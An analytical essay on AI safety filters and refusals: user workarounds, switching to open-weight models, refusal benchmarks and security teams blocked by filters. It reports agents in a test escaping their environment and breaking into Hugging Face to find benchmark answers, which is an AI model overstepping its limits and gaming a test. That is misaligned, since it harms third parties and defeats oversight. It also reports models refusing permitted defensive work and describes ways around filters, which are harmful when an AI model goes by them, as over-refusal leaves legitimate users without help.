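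Most users will not get 20 refusals in one conversation. After one planted refusal, the rate rose by less than 3 percentage points on every model. After three, it was 5.4% for the smaller Llama and 8.2% for the larger one. The planted requests were also plainly harmful, so some added caution was justified. Earlier refusals of harmless requests might have a weaker effect.

In Jordan's tests of nine hosted models, an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic made five significantly less likely to answer a later request, but made two of Anthropic's Opus models more likely to answer. An earlier ordinary question that the model had answered also lowered the chance of an answer on all nine, so part of the effect may come from having any earlier exchange. All of these tests used requests for a critical opinion about an institution, and the results may differ for code or medical questions.

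Providers' filters can create a similar problem without any change in the model's behaviour, because the flagged message stays in the conversation. Anthropic says that editing that message before retrying often helps. A user who instead adds an apology or explanation below it leaves the text that triggered the filter in place.

### What Anthropic tells users to do

Some users reword requests on the provider's advice. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page about filters aimed at weapons of mass destruction, tells people with legitimate requests how to avoid false flags. It advises them to keep their instructions simple and to leave out text that looks encoded or explain what it is for. If their application doesn't need biological or chemical information, it suggests rewording requests to avoid those subjects. They can also add context about their legitimate purpose,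 switch to an older model, send feedback or, if they are researchers, ask about vetted access.

For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again on the same model. People doing defensive security work can apply for verified access for Opus models, and Anthropic loosens the safeguards after checking who they are and what they are doing.

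Most of this advice is sensible. A long string of encoded data may be irrelevant to the question, in which case the user loses nothing by removing it. The advice to add context is harder to judge. In the cyber-defence study, models refused security requests more often when the requests included a justification. But those were older models' own refusals, while Anthropic's page is about separate filters for weapons. Anthropic gives no figures on how often an explanation works. A simple test would be to send the same harmless requests through the current filters with and without a true statement of purpose.

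The advice to avoid biology is useful for a shopping app whose instructions happen to mention bacteria, but it can't help a biologist. A cautious developer might also follow it more widely than Anthropic intended. For example, the developer of a health app could drop useful features because they expect the filter to block them, even if it would have allowed them.

### Coded language on social media

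For years, social media users have reworded their posts to get past automated filters. *Algospeak* is the coded language they use, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex". People use it both in posts that break a platform's rules and in posts about subjects the rules allow, such as sex education and suicide prevention.

Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in the UK. Users from groups marginalised by gender, sexuality, disability or ethnicity often felt that TikTok removed or hid posts that followed its rules. The survey measured what people believed, and they could easily be wrong about hidden posts, since a video may get few views because few people like it. But mistaken beliefs can still change behaviour, because a user who thinks a filter bans a word will avoid that word even if the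 filter allows it.

Feeling wrongly blocked is a poor guide to whether a filter has made a mistake. Ungless and colleagues review a survey by Haimson and colleagues in which Black, transgender and conservative users all reported having content removed. The posts that Black and transgender users described often followed the platforms' rules, while those from conservative users had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation. A provider that receives complaints about AI refusals likewise has to examine the requests themselves to tell which refusals were mistakes.

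Codes soon stop working once a platform recognises them. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote an early study of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon detects a new spelling and people move on to other codes, images or gestures. Users whose posts are harmless have to keep up with these changes too.

Heavier disguise can also make a question harder for a chatbot to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on 700 examples of Covid-19 misinformation, written at five levels of coding. As the coding became heavier, the models detected less of the misinformation but also understood the terms less well. The study used no human readers, so it is weak evidence about TikTok audiences, who may know the joke or the community a disguised post comes from. It is quite relevant to chatbots, because a model has to understand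 a disguised question to answer it, and wording obscure enough to get past a filter may also produce a worse answer.

Codes probably spread more slowly among chatbot users than on TikTok, because most chatbot conversations are private. TikTok viewers learn a code by watching videos that use it. Chatbot users have to discover a wording themselves or find it on a forum.

### How workarounds can make filters worse

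If honest users learn to disguise sensitive words or leave out their reasons, their requests look more like those of people with something to hide. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests and 10 malicious ones, and that 1% of the harmless requests and half of the malicious ones use disguised wording. Of the 105 disguised requests, 5 are malicious, or 1 in 21. If refusals then teach more honest users to disguise their wording, so that 10% of harmless requests are disguised, only 5 of 1,005 disguised requests are malicious, or 1 in 201.

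A provider that blocks disguised requests would then block ten times as many harmless ones to catch the same five malicious ones. If it stopped treating disguise as a warning sign, it would miss those five unless it had another way to detect them. Blocking more harmless requests would also give more honest users a reason to disguise theirs, making the problem worse.

Evidence supports only parts of this cycle. Kireyev's logs show that users reword requests and sometimes escalate after a refusal. The cyber-defence study suggests that leaving out a true explanation can improve the chance of an answer, but the researchers, not users, removed those explanations. Neither study followed people long enough to find out whether they made a habit of hiding context. Such a habit is plausible, since social media users have clearly formed one with algospeak.

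Providers do tighten filters in response to workarounds, as Anthropic did after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic was responding to security researchers while under government export controls, so this case is weaker evidence of how providers respond when ordinary users quietly reword their questions.

The claim that honest and evasive requests become harder to tell apart is still an inference. A provider could test it by running the same old classifier on human-checked samples of requests from successive months. If users are adapting, the classifier's accuracy should fall. The provider would need to compare similar tasks each month, because accuracy could also fall when users bring new kinds of work.

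The damage may be limited, however, because anyone can type that they are authorised, so the claim may never have been much use to a filter. If attackers make it as often as defenders do, it doesn't help distinguish them, and filtering is no less accurate when honest users leave it out. The answers may still be worse. When a user says they are defending a hospital network, a model can suggest fixes that keep the hospital running, but a stripped-down technical question leaves out the details needed to do that.

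## Switching to other models

When a model refuses a question, the user can take it to another model. This movement of users or tasks from a restricted tool to another one is called *displacement*. The user loses little if the second model is as good as the first. Malicious users can switch too, so displacement can also reduce how much harm a refusal prevents.

### How refusals divide the market

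Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this with votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They fitted a *discrete choice model*, a standard tool in economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. They used it to estimate how much users want to send risky prompts, and which AI model gives the best answer once users allow for the chance of a refusal.

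Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often than open-source models. Risky prompts were therefore the one kind on which open-source models could compete despite their lower quality.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose users value an answer from a closed model at 3, an answer from an open model at 2 and a refusal at 0. Both models answer every ordinary prompt, but the closed model refuses 60% of risky prompts and the open one 10%. The expected value of a risky prompt is then 1.2 on the closed model and 1.8 on the open one. Discrete choice models often turn such values into market shares with this formula:

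*closed model's share* = *e*^*c* / (*e*^*c* + *e*^*o*)

Here *c* and *o* are the expected values of the closed and open models. Because tastes differ, the better model wins most prompts but not all.

| Refusals of risky prompts | Closed model's share of risky prompts | Its share of all prompts, if a fifth are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Closed 60%, open 10% | 35% | 66% |
| Both 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Both 10% | 71% | 73% |

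A uniform moderation rule, strict or lenient, helps the closed model because it removes the open model's only advantage. Kireyev and Vitorino likewise found that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could make the market more concentrated. Users would then have fewer alternatives after a mistaken refusal.

The size of this effect depends on how many prompts are risky. If only 2% were, the strict uniform rule in the example would raise the closed model's overall share by about half a percentage point. The study also infers market shares from votes. Unlike LMArena voters, real users have to find a second model themselves, so they may put up with more refusals than the votes suggest.

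### What "less safe" means

Critics of displacement worry that users will move to less safe models, which could mean models that refuse fewer dangerous requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured this for biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, of which 398 ask for information that a model should withhold from the general public. The other 144 are harmless, though many touch on risky subjects. The researchers sent each prompt ten times to 52 models.

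Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The strictest open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4%. Open-weight models have since become stricter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% for the company's open-weight model, Beam, the second-highest rate among 13 open models. Reflection used different AI judges, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

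The models that refused most of the dangerous prompts also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, whereas most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. A biologist could therefore have good reason to prefer a model that ranks as less safe on the benchmark. But providers can make a model refuse more dangerous prompts without making it refuse many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of dangerous prompts from 45.5% to 73.5% and still answered nearly as many harmless ones as before.

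"Less safe" can also mean that nobody can step in when someone misuses the model. The provider of a hosted model can monitor conversations, ban users, update its filters and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse. AISI's testers didn't need to do that when DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of their hacking tasks, because they could retry until it complied. Beam's 64.6% therefore describes the model as Reflection released it, and an attacker might face far fewer refusals.

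Whether switching models endangers anyone depends on who switches. A nurse who takes a question about overdoses to an open-weight model is no more dangerous than before, although the answer may be worse, whereas an attacker who switches escapes the original provider's monitoring.

### Running a model oneself

Some users gain from the same lack of outside control. AISI notes that people can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer and can adapt it to their own tasks. ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, gives the example of a browser with an assistant that runs on the user's device. A local assistant would help people who avoid sensitive questions because they fear the provider's logs, though a court might still demand files from their computer.

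A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it, but a hosted model can change within weeks. In the BioTIER tests, GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the dangerous prompts in May and 52.3% in July, while the rate for xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. If refusals rose instead, a laboratory's software that relies on a hosted model could suddenly stop working.

But few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people who switch to such a model will use it through a company's servers, and that company can also keep logs and add filters.

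Smaller models avoid this problem but can do less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants using a model on a phone that has no signal. Users who switch may also meet new refusals. In Reflection's own tests, Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests.

### Price, quality and the June export restrictions

Many people would use open-weight models even if hosted ones never refused, because they are cheaper. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which draws on usage data from Microsoft Azure and the model marketplace OpenRouter, found open models to be 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same intelligence. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

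Open models have also improved. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the two months before August 21 a breakout period, pointing to open models that can do many of the same coding tasks as Anthropic's for a fraction of the cost.

That period came just after the US government's export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had led the company to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. Katie Moussouris, another security expert, had seen the Amazon findings behind the restrictions and said the prompts in them were meant to support defensive work. Researchers also warned that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers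 would keep using similar tools.

People who switched while Fable 5 was unavailable did so because they had lost the whole model, like the Italian programmers during the ChatGPT ban, so it would be a mistake to count them as driven away by refusals. But the withdrawal gave every customer a reason to keep a second model ready, and customers who have one can also use it after a refusal.

Fable 5 launched with its wide filters on June 9, the restrictions followed within days, GLM-5.2 appeared the same month, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Any of these events could have increased the use of open-weight models that summer, but they came too close together to separate their effects by looking at total usage.

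Displacement can also fail to show up in market shares. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), another study of OpenRouter data, found that people use several models side by side. They can send a refused question to another model and keep using the first for everything else.

A marketplace like OpenRouter could directly measure how much switching refusals cause if it had permission to analyse its customers' prompts. It would count how often an account sends nearly the same prompt to a different model within a few minutes of a refusal, and compare that with how often this happens after an answer. The difference would separate the effect of refusals from that of price, because prices would be the same in both cases.

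### How close open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

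Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. The delay seems to be longer for hacking. AISI compared models on short tasks and on a simulated attack against a company network, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Delay | Source |
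|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open-weight model | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Best available at each date | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

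The gap in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) says Epoch AI's four-month estimate is probably too low, because closed labs keep their most capable models to themselves. This matters little for refusals, because users can't switch away from models they never had access to.

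Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights, to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five sixths of its improvement over K3.

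Removing hacking material from a model's training data has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse, because an attacker who downloads the weights can't unlock an ability the model never learned and would have to train it on that material first. But the removal weakens the model for defenders too. A hosted provider can loosen its filter for a security team it has checked, while a team that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same weaker model as everyone else.

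### Can attackers switch too?

The provider's blocking rule depends on *q*, the share of malicious users who have no equal substitute for the answer. The BioTIER results support a low *q* for biology. Marshall and colleagues checked what someone could learn by "model shopping", taking each dangerous question to whichever model would answer it. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions, and six models together answered 388. Even without open-weight models, a shopper in July could have gotten answers to about 60% of the questions from four leading hosted models, although Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of those answers.

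*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the benchmark's developer, SecureBio, concludes that the strictest safeguards offer "little practical security" while capable and permissive open-weight models are free. The benchmark can't fully support that conclusion because it counted any substantive reply as an answer, even an inaccurate one. It therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek's answers could replace correct ones from Claude.

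Reflection's tests partly fill this gap. On a set of difficult questions about virology laboratory work, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. So at least one open-weight model has expert-level knowledge of the subject and answers most of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. That knowledge may not translate into practical help. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology laboratory tasks. If the newest hosted models can give such help and open-weight ones can't, *q* could still be high, but with a delay of only a few months, this would be unlikely to last.

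The best evidence for a high *q* comes from hacking. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that one test had 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code on the target in any of them, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. The agencies tested the closed US models with their outer safeguards switched off, which is the right comparison for *q* because it shows what attackers would gain if providers removed their filters.

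Those filters may have helped to create the gap. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The news site The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, few of them would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such answers. In that case, blocking requests on a hosted model would also keep some dangerous skills out of its open competitors.

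Any such protection seems to have been brief. Kimi K3 scored 33% on the test, and its successor, released three months later, scored 90.5% before Moonshot removed the hacking material. The test may not include anything as hard as the V8 tasks, so hosted models could still be far ahead on the hardest attacks.

This evidence suggests that *q* varies by task and falls over time. It is probably high for the hardest exploits when a new hosted model comes out, and drops within months as open-weight models catch up. AISI treats that delay as time for defenders to prepare. For work that older models can already do, such as the demonstration code in the Amazon findings, *q* is low from the start.

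Harmless users can switch too, which changes the calculation. Let *d* be the share of harmless users who have no equal substitute, and suppose that those who have one lose nothing by using it. Blocking is then worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)/*p* < (*q/d*)·(*H/B*).

If attackers and defenders can switch equally easily, *q* and *d* cancel out. Blocking prevents little harm but also hinders little legitimate work, so the best policy is the same as if nobody could switch. The case for blocking weakens when attackers find substitutes more easily than everyone else.

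For example, suppose *H* is ten million times *B* and *q* is 1 in 10,000. If *d* is also 1 in 10,000, it is worth blocking up to ten million harmless requests to stop one malicious one. If *d* is 1 in 10, meaning that one harmless user in ten has no substitute, the limit falls to 10,000.

Attackers can probably switch models more easily than defenders, because a hospital or bank may forbid its staff to use an unapproved model and an attacker has no such rules. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a related disagreement. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.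 If Papadatos is right about the speed of attackers, that is a reason to keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight models, but it also means that a filter on a hosted model will delay the hospital for longer than the gang.

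## Coding and security work

Hugging Face, which runs a large public library of AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026. Its investigators had to switch models because the hosted models they tried first refused much of the work. Programmers doing lower-stakes work met similar blocks that spring and summer, sometimes on code unrelated to security. Providers filter security work because the same models can help people attack computer systems. AI-assisted attacks became much more common that autumn.

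### The Hugging Face break-in

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had given its models a hard benchmark, reduced their refusals and left off its usual classifiers to test their hacking ability. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

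Hugging Face knew none of this when it began to investigate. An AI-based monitoring system had raised the alarm, and the investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they needed to use the log to establish the order of events, identify the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives a later count of 17,600 and reports that most of the actions failed. The ones that mattered were therefore scattered among thousands of failed ones. With AI agents, the investigators finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

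To do this, the agents had to read the log, which was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face first sent this material to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked it. The company didn't name the models at first, but its longer report of July 27 identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The investigators then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines.

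Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the credentials in the log inside the company. That would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had not refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) explains that everyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. OpenAI has since given the company verified access to its models.

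Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, as saying the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Sacks saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restrictions on them.

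### How much the refusals mattered

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, wrote that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. This is probably true, but the delay may have been short. In its disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned blocked requests only in connection with the log analysis. It did not say how much time was lost to them or suggest that the intruders got further because a model refused.

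Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared, because hosting open-weight models is its business. A hospital or a small firm might have needed days to get GLM-5.2 running. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether companies without expensive hardware would be helpless in the same position. Another replied that four small machines could run the model.

Hugging Face complained that the filters can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and here the two might have sent exactly the same text. An attacker could benefit from an analysis of their own commands. If their agents failed most of the time, they could paste in the log and ask which attempts had come closest to working.

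The better objection to the block is that the attacker could also have asked GLM-5.2 that question. In the provider's rule, *q* was close to zero for this task, so the refusals hindered Hugging Face and protected almost nobody. Sacks's argument therefore holds for log analysis but not for harder tasks, such as the browser exploits where Kimi K3 never succeeded and the strongest closed models often did.

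Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cyber classifier, which Anthropic expected to flag more harmless requests. Hugging Face sent its logs about two weeks later. The classifier may have caused some of the blocks, but probably not all of them, since Opus refused as well.

Several writers saw the episode as the reverse of what people had expected. The security company Sophos noted that attackers were supposed to use open-weight models while defenders used the best closed ones, and Hugging Face similarly wrote that no usage policy bound the attacker. But these intruders had few safeguards only because OpenAI had removed them for a test. A criminal using GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's ordinary service would have been subject to its classifiers. The incident is therefore good evidence that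 filters can obstruct defenders, but not that ordinary attackers escape them.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, focuses more on trade policy. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but argues that a US ban on them would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. This slightly overstates the problem, because Hugging Face could still have tried an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, though that model might have done the work less well.

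### Complaints about Opus 4.7

Hugging Face's log contained attack code, but many of the programmers who complained about Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026 were not working with any. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* summarises a report by The Register on the model's updated classifier. Claude Code users had posted a growing number of complaints about mistaken policy blocks since October 2025, including over 30 in April 2026. The model had refused prompts in Russian and material for a cybersecurity class. Some users whom Anthropic had approved for security work were still blocked when they used the model through its API.

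These complaint counts can't show how often the classifier was wrong. Claude Code's use may have grown. If complaints rise from 5 to 30 a month while use triples, complaints relative to use have only doubled. People who have read about a problem are also more likely to report it.

Cursor, the company behind a popular code editor, was in a better position to judge, because it passes many customers' requests to Anthropic. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the filters were noticeably stricter than those on Opus 4.6 and produced many false positives on legitimate code. The reply gave no numbers, and Cursor had an obvious reason to say the fault wasn't its own. The staff member advised the customer to try another model, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6.

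In another thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a developer had worked on an internal company project with Opus 4.6 for a few weeks without trouble. After moving to Opus 4.7, the developer got a policy error on every action. The project was the same, so the new model's filters are the most likely cause. The developer couldn't switch back to Opus 4.6 either, and the work stopped.

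Retrying didn't always help. The user in *Claude opus 4.7* trying to switch a setting from true to false found that blocks became more frequent as they repeated the same prompt. The text that triggered the filter may have stayed in the conversation, or the increase may have been chance. The same user reported a block on a request to write "Hello, world!", the traditional first exercise in learning to program.

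### Ordinary code that looks dangerous

Fable 5 brought a wider safety margin and more complaints in June. According to *False Positives*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, developers found that routine work could switch them to the older Opus model. In one case, a request to scan source code for unused lines triggered the switch. Developers who wrote low-level software in C, C++ and Rust or used Windows' own programming interface seemed to have the most trouble. The words "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" could each set off the filter.

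Two of these words are ordinary programming terms. In Rust, the keyword "unsafe" marks code whose memory use the compiler can't fully check. A "hook" is code that runs when a certain event occurs, such as a mouse click. Flagging these words still has some basis, because mistakes in low-level code cause many serious vulnerabilities and attackers study that code closely. But maintainers have to study the same code to fix it.

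Anthropic's overall figure, that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback, doesn't show how heavily the filters affected these programmers. If security and low-level programming made up 4% of sessions, all of them could have had a fallback and the overall figure would still be below 5%. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as "quite sensitive" but consistent with Anthropic's stated concerns.

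Anthropic has argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this argument from the company's explanation of why it first hid Fable 5's intervention against people building rival models. Anthropic later called hiding the intervention the wrong choice, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The same reasoning applies to the cyber filters, which were visible from the start, so users are told when they are blocked but may also be blocked more often than they would be by a hidden filter.

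### A refused security review

Sometimes the blocked task is entirely defensive. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office tasks that Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, had released with Rohit Prsad. Ng's team asked two coding agents to look for flaws. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the job to a less capable model. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks on the program and then refused to continue. The team completed the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

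Ng wrote that he saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so anyone could download it, call it their own and ask for the same review. A filter that allowed Ng's request would allow theirs too, unless the provider could check who owned the project.

That doesn't show the filter is justified, because an attacker could also have used GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Ng's success with them suggests a low *q*, but Ng doesn't report what they found or whether Fable 5 would have found more. If Fable 5 can find flaws that they miss, refusing hurts Ng's team more, but answering would also help an attacker more. Ng also has an interest here, since the letter promotes OpenWorker as the tool that did the job.

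A British government trial gives some idea of what defenders lose when they can't run such reviews. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre describes how teams from nine public bodies spent a month using AI to scan publicly available government code. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. Some were critical weaknesses, which the departments have since fixed. The teams found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

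The £32 excludes staff time spent checking the models' work, and some of the findings were problems the departments already knew about and had contained. It is still a very low price for finding even a few critical flaws. Attackers can read the same public code and could presumably scan it just as cheaply. The trial is therefore a strong reason to let defenders search first, and a reason to worry that attackers may be searching too.

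### What a block costs

A programmer at the keyboard may lose a minute rewording a request that was blocked by mistake. The delay is longer when an agent is working alone. If a developer starts a job at six in the evening and a block stops the agent at seven, the developer may not notice until nine the next morning, 14 hours later. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that users could hand over their hardest coding work with confidence, but people who do so are the least likely to be watching when a filter intervenes.

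Long tasks are also more likely to run into a block. If *r* is the chance of a mistaken block at each step, and each step is independent of the others, the chance of at least one block in a task of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Chance of a mistaken block per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |

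A filter that is wrong once in a thousand steps would hardly bother someone asking a few questions, but it would interrupt about two in five of the longest tasks in the table. Real blocks are not independent and probably cluster in certain projects, because the same files keep setting off the filter. As a result, fewer tasks are interrupted than the table suggests, but those that are may be almost impossible to finish, as happened to the developer who got an error on every action.

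An agent that stops partway can leave its user with misleading results. When Codex stopped, Ng's team had a list of possible attacks but didn't know which would work. A less careful team might mistake an unfinished review for one that found no problems. An agent that stops while changing a program could also leave some files updated and others not, so that the program no longer runs.

Falling back to another model avoids the stop but may give a weaker answer, and how much weaker depends on the task. The teams in the British trial concluded that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well when people organise the work properly, so switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might not matter much for that task. Switching from Fable to Opus would have been of limited use to Hugging Face because Opus models were also refusing.

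Users can also miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded it in a separate log, not in the answer. People testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which answers had come from Opus 4.8. A company comparing coding tools could overlook this and judge Fable 5 by the older model's work.

### Keeping a second model ready

Some advisers to security teams concluded from the Hugging Face case that relying on one hosted model is dangerous. Cisco Talos calls the time defenders lose to filters a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers don't face it. Talos recommends that organisations take control of the safeguards on the models they use, either by running a model themselves or by renting computing power from a company that adds no filters. Another option is an automatic gateway that detects a refusal and sends the request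 to a smaller model with fewer restrictions. Talos also suggests that companies in the same industry could share the cost of a model for emergencies.

Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it may profit if companies follow this advice. Parts of the argument are also stronger than the evidence supports. Talos claims that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders now accept restrictions without getting a better model in return. But AISI still measured a gap of several months in hacking ability in the summer. Talos also asserts, without giving a source, that state-backed hackers banned by providers moved to models on their own machines.

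Its simplest suggestion is sound regardless of who makes it: security teams should measure how often their model refuses them. They can then decide whether a second model is worth the trouble. Let *K* be the yearly cost of keeping one ready, *T* the hours it would save in an emergency and *v* the cost of an hour's delay. Preparing is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an emergency is greater than

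*K* / (*T·v*).

Suppose preparation costs $20,000 a year and would save ten hours when the team needs the model. If an hour's delay costs $10,000, the team should prepare if it expects to need the model more than once in five years. If an hour costs $100,000, a 2% chance of needing it each year is enough. Preparation will often be worth paying for at a large online company, but usually not for a freelance programmer, who will probably just pay for a second subscription.

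Having a second model ready also makes it easier to leave the first one for good. Ng reports hearing from several security officers who were frustrated that leading closed models wouldn't help them. If these customers move their work elsewhere, the provider can no longer see it or learn from its mistakes. This loss is plausible, but a few conversations with unhappy customers can't show how many have moved.

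### Why providers filter security work

Providers have good reasons to be strict, and those reasons have become stronger during 2026. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) observes that many professionals could do terrible damage but hardly ever do. Doctors know how to poison people without leaving a trace, and engineers know where to put explosives on a bridge. The long training that gives them these skills also teaches them a moral code. AI can give people the ability without the training, so the number of capable attackers could grow much faster than the number of experts.

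AI's hacking ability is also growing quickly. AISI measures it by the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they would take a human. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated that it was doubling every eight months, or growing less than threefold a year.

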